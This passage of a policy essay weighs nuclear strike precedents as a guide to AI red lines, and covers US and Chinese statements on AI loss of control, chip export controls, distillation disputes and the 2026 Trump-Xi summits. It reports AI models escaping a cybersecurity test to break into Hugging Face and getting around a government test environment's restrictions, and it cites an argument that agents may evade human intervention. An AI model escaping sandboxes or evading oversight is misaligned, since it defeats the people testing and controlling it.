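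Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate the effect of earlier violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Fox and colleagues reproduced the estimate in 2020 from the original data and code. Reproducing it confirms the calculation but can't show whether the list of cases is complete or whether officials who discussed an attack were serious.

The findings support the claim that a frightened state will act despite the consequences. But these states feared what a hostile government would do with a bomb, which corresponds to the fear of domination in the AI debate. A government that trusted its rival's intentions and doubted only its competence would not fit the pattern. The United States and China fought each other in Korea but have not fought since 1953, and their foreign policies often conflict. Because only China has a highly autocratic government,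 the findings suggest that an American attack on a Chinese project is more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one.

The study measures when states attack, not how long the target takes to recover. The only evidence on recovery comes from individual cases, where the setback ranges from perhaps a few months in Iran to a permanent end to the programme in Syria. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. According to the brief, the danger is greatest when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities. A leading AI power would likewise already have advanced AI capabilities.

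### Threats that leave no strike to count

A list of attacks is a poor guide to whether threats work, because no attack follows when a threat works. The table shows two hypothetical worlds with a hundred countries each.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Never wanted a bomb | 50 | 75 |
| Wanted one but held back for fear of attack | 30 | 5 |
| Went ahead and suffered an attack | 20 | 20 |
| Share of would-be builders that the threat deterred | 60% | 20% |

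A historian would find twenty attacks and eighty countries without a programme in both worlds. The threat is three times as effective in World A, but the historian could learn this only by knowing what governments privately thought. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this problem is worst where programmes are easiest to see.

Fuhrmann and Kreps avoid part of the problem by including attacks that states considered but did not carry out. Their data still can't include a government that dropped the idea of a bomb before anyone else noticed.

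Some successes are documented. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret work on nuclear weapons, and both gave way. Washington had threatened to withdraw its support and protection rather than to bomb them. That is a strong threat against a dependent ally, which keeps the protection if it complies. Neither the United States nor China has anything similar to withhold from the other.

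The countries that were attacked were also probably more determined than most, because they went ahead despite knowing the risk, so an average target may be less defiant. The attackers tended to choose targets they thought they could destroy. Israel bombed single reactors in Iraq and Syria, but for years it left alone Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. Past strikes therefore probably succeeded more often than a state could expect if it had no choice of target.

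### How far the comparison with AI reaches

A nuclear programme poses little danger to the country that builds it. Accidents happen, but no government has given up a bomb for fear that it would escape control and destroy the country. In this respect, an AI red line should be easier to hold than a nuclear one, because the bolder state in an AI race, unlike Saddam Hussein, has a danger threshold of its own that better evidence might lower.

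In the nuclear cases, the states making threats kept the weapon they denied to others, so China, Iraq and Iran could reasonably suspect that the aim was to preserve an advantage. A cautious state that had halted its own AI projects at the red line would be asking rivals to accept a limit it already observed, and nuclear history contains no good example of this. The nuclear record may therefore overstate how much suspicion such a state would face, but it is a fair guide if the state makes threats while continuing its own AI work.

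Most of the targets were much weaker than the states threatening them. Iraq, Syria and Libya could not seriously damage the United States, and Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without nuclear weapons. Their finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is therefore weak evidence about Washington and Beijing, which could destroy each other's cities. The nearest precedent is from 1969, when Moscow debated attacking China. China had tested nuclear weapons but had few ways to deliver them, and the Soviet Union still did not attack. No state has struck North Korea's nuclear sites either, although for most of the program's history North Korea relied on little more than artillery near Seoul to deter an attack.

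Nuclear material is also much easier to measure than AI capability. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh a container and test what is in it. Negotiators can write a numerical limit on enrichment into an agreement, as they did with Iran in 2015. But the United States and Iran still disagree about where the limit should be, and since the bombing of June 2025 inspectors have been unable to verify how much of Iran's most enriched uranium remains or where it is.

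## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI warnings

It is harder to tell which government would make the threat over AI than it was in the nuclear disputes, where it was obvious. Chinese official documents discuss loss of control more seriously than President Trump's public remarks do, yet Beijing has not offered to stop at any level of AI capability. The loudest calls to slow down come from American companies, and Trump rejected them in September 2026.

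### What each government has said about loss of control

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces China's written warnings to a September 2024 safety framework, which the country's internet regulator oversaw. The framework said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A revised version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control.

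The starkest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals, which could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that traditional evaluations can hardly predict what advanced AI agents will be able to do, which is close to MIRI's objection to red lines based on capability.

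It is unclear how much weight the article carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the reactions, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The passage was at least deliberate, because Qiushi's website published it again on 27 November in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

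The article calls for red lines without saying where they are, and it also wants governments to leave industry room to experiment. *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (Zhang, 2026), written for the *People's Daily* by the head of a regional academy of social sciences, calls for close monitoring, audits and a human backup for high-risk systems. These measures are ways to continue development more safely, and neither article names a level of capability at which China should stop.

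Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), an earlier commentary on Qiushi's website, quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans will lose control of AI completely. It also quoted a sceptic, but noted that more and more people regard the risk as real. Even so, it said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. By the break-even formula given earlier, a state that accepted 10% as the risk of its own next step should continue only if losing control would be less than nine times as bad as success would be good. At 20%, the limit is four times. A government that still wanted to continue might expect less harm than that, hope to reduce the risk along the way, or assume that others would build the technology anyway.

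Another Chinese fear is that people will misuse AI. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his concern that hostile users could endanger China's political system and ideology and find weaknesses in critical systems. A government with that fear might restrict what AI may say and who may use it without slowing the development of more capable models.

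Trump's remarks have been less consistent. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes", which he said included climate change. By late November, jacquesthibs reports, he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Either he had become more worried or he was describing the same position more diplomatically after meeting Xi.

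His choice of words has also made American policy harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. On the same day, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The new term seems to cover ordinary chatbots as well as systems that greatly exceed human abilities. A treaty limiting "super intelligence" would therefore need to specify a level of capability, or the two sides could disagree widely about which systems it banned.

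### Companies and scientists

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the leading companies to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

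Beijing can learn little about Washington's intentions from such a pause. Anthropic can stop its own work but cannot stop its American competitors, and it cannot promise how the government would behave if China stopped too. The sacrifice is also too small to be much of a signal.

Chinese companies sound more relaxed than *Qiushi*. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect it to far exceed them. A developer with that expectation has less reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

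Some Chinese scientists are more cautious. Xiao (2026), in *How Do We Draw Boundaries for AI Agents?*, reports a November speech by Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but argues that even without consciousness, an agent that gives more weight to its goal than to its constraints may treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to avoid it. He would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and let it use resources but not expand its control over them without limit. These limits would forbid an intelligence recursion but let AI design its successors if people approved each step.

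### Which state is the cautious one

In official documents, China appears more worried than the United States about losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", while Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. But neither government has said at what level of danger it would stop. China's labs are still trying to catch up, so its leaders can warn about the most advanced systems without giving up anything those labs are about to build.

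The American position may be no firmer. Many of the people closest to the most advanced systems want a slower pace, and so do some members of Congress. If they persuaded this president or the next, the United States could suddenly become the more cautious state. China could become less cautious if its companies took the lead and its government decided its methods of control were good enough.

The two governments may also fear different things. On the earlier scale, China might want to stop at 60 because of the threat to Communist Party rule, while the United States might accept that risk but refuse to go beyond 70 for fear of a runaway system. Each could then regard the other as reckless. Public evidence doesn't show which government has the lower danger threshold, and since both thresholds may depend on who is ahead, even the governments might not know.

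### How Beijing reads American warnings

Chinese media reported the American alarm of September 2026 prominently. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a report from the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report reached Chinese readers on 10 September. Within days, the newspaper attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

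The second article did not have to contradict the first, because a reader can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still suspect an American company that wants everyone to slow down while it is ahead. Amodei gave Chinese readers particular grounds for suspicion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), which supported strict limits on chip sales to China and argued that they could leave the United States and its allies as the only countries with the most powerful AI, at least for a time. Someone who sincerely fears both Chinese dominance and loss of control over AI could hold these views together, but a Chinese official would struggle to tell which fear was behind a particular proposal.

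Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development while issuing warnings of its own, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. In the Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering", and that its more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart.

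In his essay, Chen warned that two advanced American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. An American researcher may see a model that is very good at breaking into computers as evidence that AI is becoming hard to control, but a Chinese security minister also sees a weapon that a rival controls. His fear of that weapon may grow as Americans describe more convincingly what their systems can do.

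Other Chinese writers accept the danger but blame American policy for it. Zhong's commentary followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong argued that the United States leaves AI development to the market and gives too little attention to safety, and cited the break-in as proof. This is almost the reverse of the pretext argument, since an American failure persuades the Chinese writer that the risk is real. It also makes a voluntary Chinese halt look unfair, because the halt would benefit the country that caused the problem.

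Chinese models have had similar problems. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. If such incidents happened in both countries, each would have evidence it could accept without trusting the other, and this could give the bolder state a reason to stop. American evidence about Chinese models might therefore persuade Beijing more than another warning about American ones, provided Chinese engineers could repeat the tests.

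A Fudan University commentary (2026) on Trump's visit to China in May is more hopeful about relations with Washington. It calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomes the place of AI in a more practical strategic dialogue. The commentary is about diplomacy, not an American demand to stop, so it shows only that Chinese academics do not interpret every approach from Washington as hostile.

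### How Washington reads calls for restraint

Trump has his own version of the pretext argument. ChinaTechNews reports that on 26 September he accused people who wanted to slow AI of trying to "stop our progress" because the United States was far ahead of China. He seems to have meant his domestic critics rather than the Chinese government, since before meeting Xi he said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

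Some people in the United States also suspect that AI companies have commercial motives for their warnings. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require outside tests and let the government block risky training. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which implies that established companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. If officials in Washington doubt a warning from an American company, officials in Beijing are unlikely to trust it more.

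Some American analysts think China uses diplomacy to gain time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Xi's talk of "constructive strategic stability" in May seemed aimed at extending the trade truce and gaining more time and strategic space. It adds that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. This judgement about Chinese diplomacy in general is consistent with the idea that China's AI safety proposals are an attempt to slow the front-runner, but it is not direct evidence of that.

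Qing's article could strengthen such suspicions. Alongside the warning about human survival, Qing complains that "individual countries" have imposed repeated rounds of export controls and broken up the AI supply chain, and blames such policies for declining trust between the major powers. An American sceptic could read this as an offer to cooperate on safety in exchange for chips. A more sympathetic reader could answer that people in both countries have warned about trust, and that a writer in a Party journal would be expected to criticise American trade policy whatever the subject.

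Rendall and colleagues take the sympathetic view further, recommending that the United States improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation, and avoid provoking China into a race it doesn't yet seem determined to run. If they are right about China, American officials who insist that a race is under way may help start one. But they are assessing China's present intentions, which could change if its companies came closer to superintelligence.

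### Chip controls as a partial test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls give some evidence about how China responds to pressure on its AI projects, but they are an incomplete test of the argument about threats, because a supply restriction works whether or not the target cooperates. Washington also hasn't offered to lift the controls if China stops at 40.

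Restricting chip supplies is also much less dangerous than attacking a data centre. A country that refuses to sell chips leaves existing ones intact and sends no forces or malware across a border. China can retaliate through trade, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, without either side coming close to war. A moderate response to chip controls is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to sabotage.

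The stated reasons for the controls made suspicion likely. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Neither policy was based mainly on fear of losing control, because a government with that fear would not want a lead for its own sake, and a share of the revenue would not make the chips safer.

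There is good evidence that a shortage of chips has slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had always been the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Hongqi Wengao's *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026), from a Party journal, admits that China still depends on others for its best training chips and that its own software and hardware are incomplete. Official writers have little reason to exaggerate such weaknesses.

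Chinese models remain close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure measures how far ahead China would have been without controls, and American companies may also have better unreleased models. But controls have not kept China out of the competition. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that by September Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Low prices could explain much of that success.

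The same article in *Hongqi Wengao* supports the claim that pressure backfires. It argues that outside obstacles often stimulate innovation, and that blocked supplies and large domestic demand could free China from the Western habit of relying on ever more computing power. But it argues for what ought to happen without measuring what has. DeepSeek's efficient methods are a more concrete example, although efficiency saves money even when chips are plentiful. Further evidence came in 2025, when Washington allowed H20 sales again. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the chips. By then Beijing seemed willing to accept worse hardware to reduce its dependence on the United States. But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated this policy rather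 than creating it.

Chip controls could slow a country at first and speed it up later. Suppose China starts at level 30 and would advance 10 levels a year with unrestricted chips. Controls reduce that pace to 7 levels a year for three years, after which a stronger domestic chip industry raises it to 15.

| Level of capability | Years without controls | Years with controls | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
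| 40 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Five months later |
| 51 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Eleven months later |
| 70 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Three months later |
| 80 | 5.0 | 4.9 | Slightly earlier |

A government that thought AI became dangerous at level 50 would consider this policy a success, while one that put the danger at level 80 would consider it a mistake. If China's chip industry brought progress back only to 10 levels a year, the delay would stay at eleven months. Whether the controls backfire therefore depends on how good Chinese chips become and how soon AI reaches the dangerous level.

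A successful restriction slows China while American companies continue, so it can preserve an American lead without lowering the highest level of AI capability that anyone reaches. To impose a safety threshold on both countries, the United States would have to stop its own projects too.

### Remote access to chips

Chinese companies could get around some of the restrictions by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or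 more if it loses this overseas access completely.

That forecast is strong evidence that access to chips still matters, but a company hoping for looser rules might exaggerate the damage. The rule is also too new to show whether Chinese developers will find substitutes.

Remote access may have helped a cautious American government, because the owner of an overseas data centre can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut the customer off without an attack. If Chinese companies move their training to domestic chips, both abilities will disappear. A stricter rule might therefore slow dangerous projects for a time but make later ones harder to detect.

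The rule also applies to customers because they are Chinese, not because their AI is unsafe. Beijing would have more reason to believe that Washington's motive is safety if Washington offered licences to developers that stayed below an agreed capability level and accepted inspections. The offer would be convincing only if American companies followed the same limit.

### Accusations of copying

American officials also object to Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A White House memo reported in May accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese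 companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation.

Beijing called American accusations of AI theft "groundless". Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The practice is common, and companies disagree about where ordinary learning from a competitor becomes theft. Whether or not the accusations are justified, the dispute gives Beijing another reason to think Washington wants to preserve its lead.

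Distillation also affects which country can set the binding line. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. If so, an American halt would also slow Chinese developers, who would soon run out of stronger models to copy. The United States could then lower the danger threshold for both countries without threatening anyone. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, China could continue on its own, though perhaps more slowly.

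### The September and November meetings

Trump and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments also planned a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

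The Chinese foreign ministry's wording was more reserved. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the leaders had held "in-depth discussions" on AI and that China respected the American term. That stops short of agreeing to use it. Both governments did announce the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

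Yang describes the channel as little more than an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent body of technical experts. It could still be useful if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other. A quick explanation might persuade the victim that the attack was an accident, although the officials would probably need technical evidence to be believed. The channel would be much less useful for deciding whether a secret project had crossed a danger threshold.

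On 26 September, Trump said he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work because the United States was leading. That position allows most of what an incident channel requires, but it would make the deeper inspections needed for a capability limit much harder to arrange.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on joint guardrails. According to jacquesthibs, Bessent also reported an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, and the Chinese government's brief account gives little more detail. The principle about military decisions resembles one that Xi and President Biden agreed on in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

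None of the reported agreements sets a capability threshold. Public accounts don't show whether the leaders discussed one in private, and "joint guardrails" could mean anything from a limit on self-improvement to an exchange of safety advice. The talks continued while Washington tightened its chip controls, which counts against the strongest version of the backfire claim, that pressure ends cooperation. Qing may still be right that the controls have made joint risk assessments harder, since neither meeting seems to have produced any.

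These exchanges also do not test the central claim about threats. Neither Trump's reported remarks nor the *Qiushi* article threatens preventive action against the other country's AI projects, and the summit agreements do not mention it. The remedies in the article are regulation, monitoring and cooperation, while Chen's answer to dangerous American models was to strengthen China's defences. Either government could be preparing covert sabotage, but a plan cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it.
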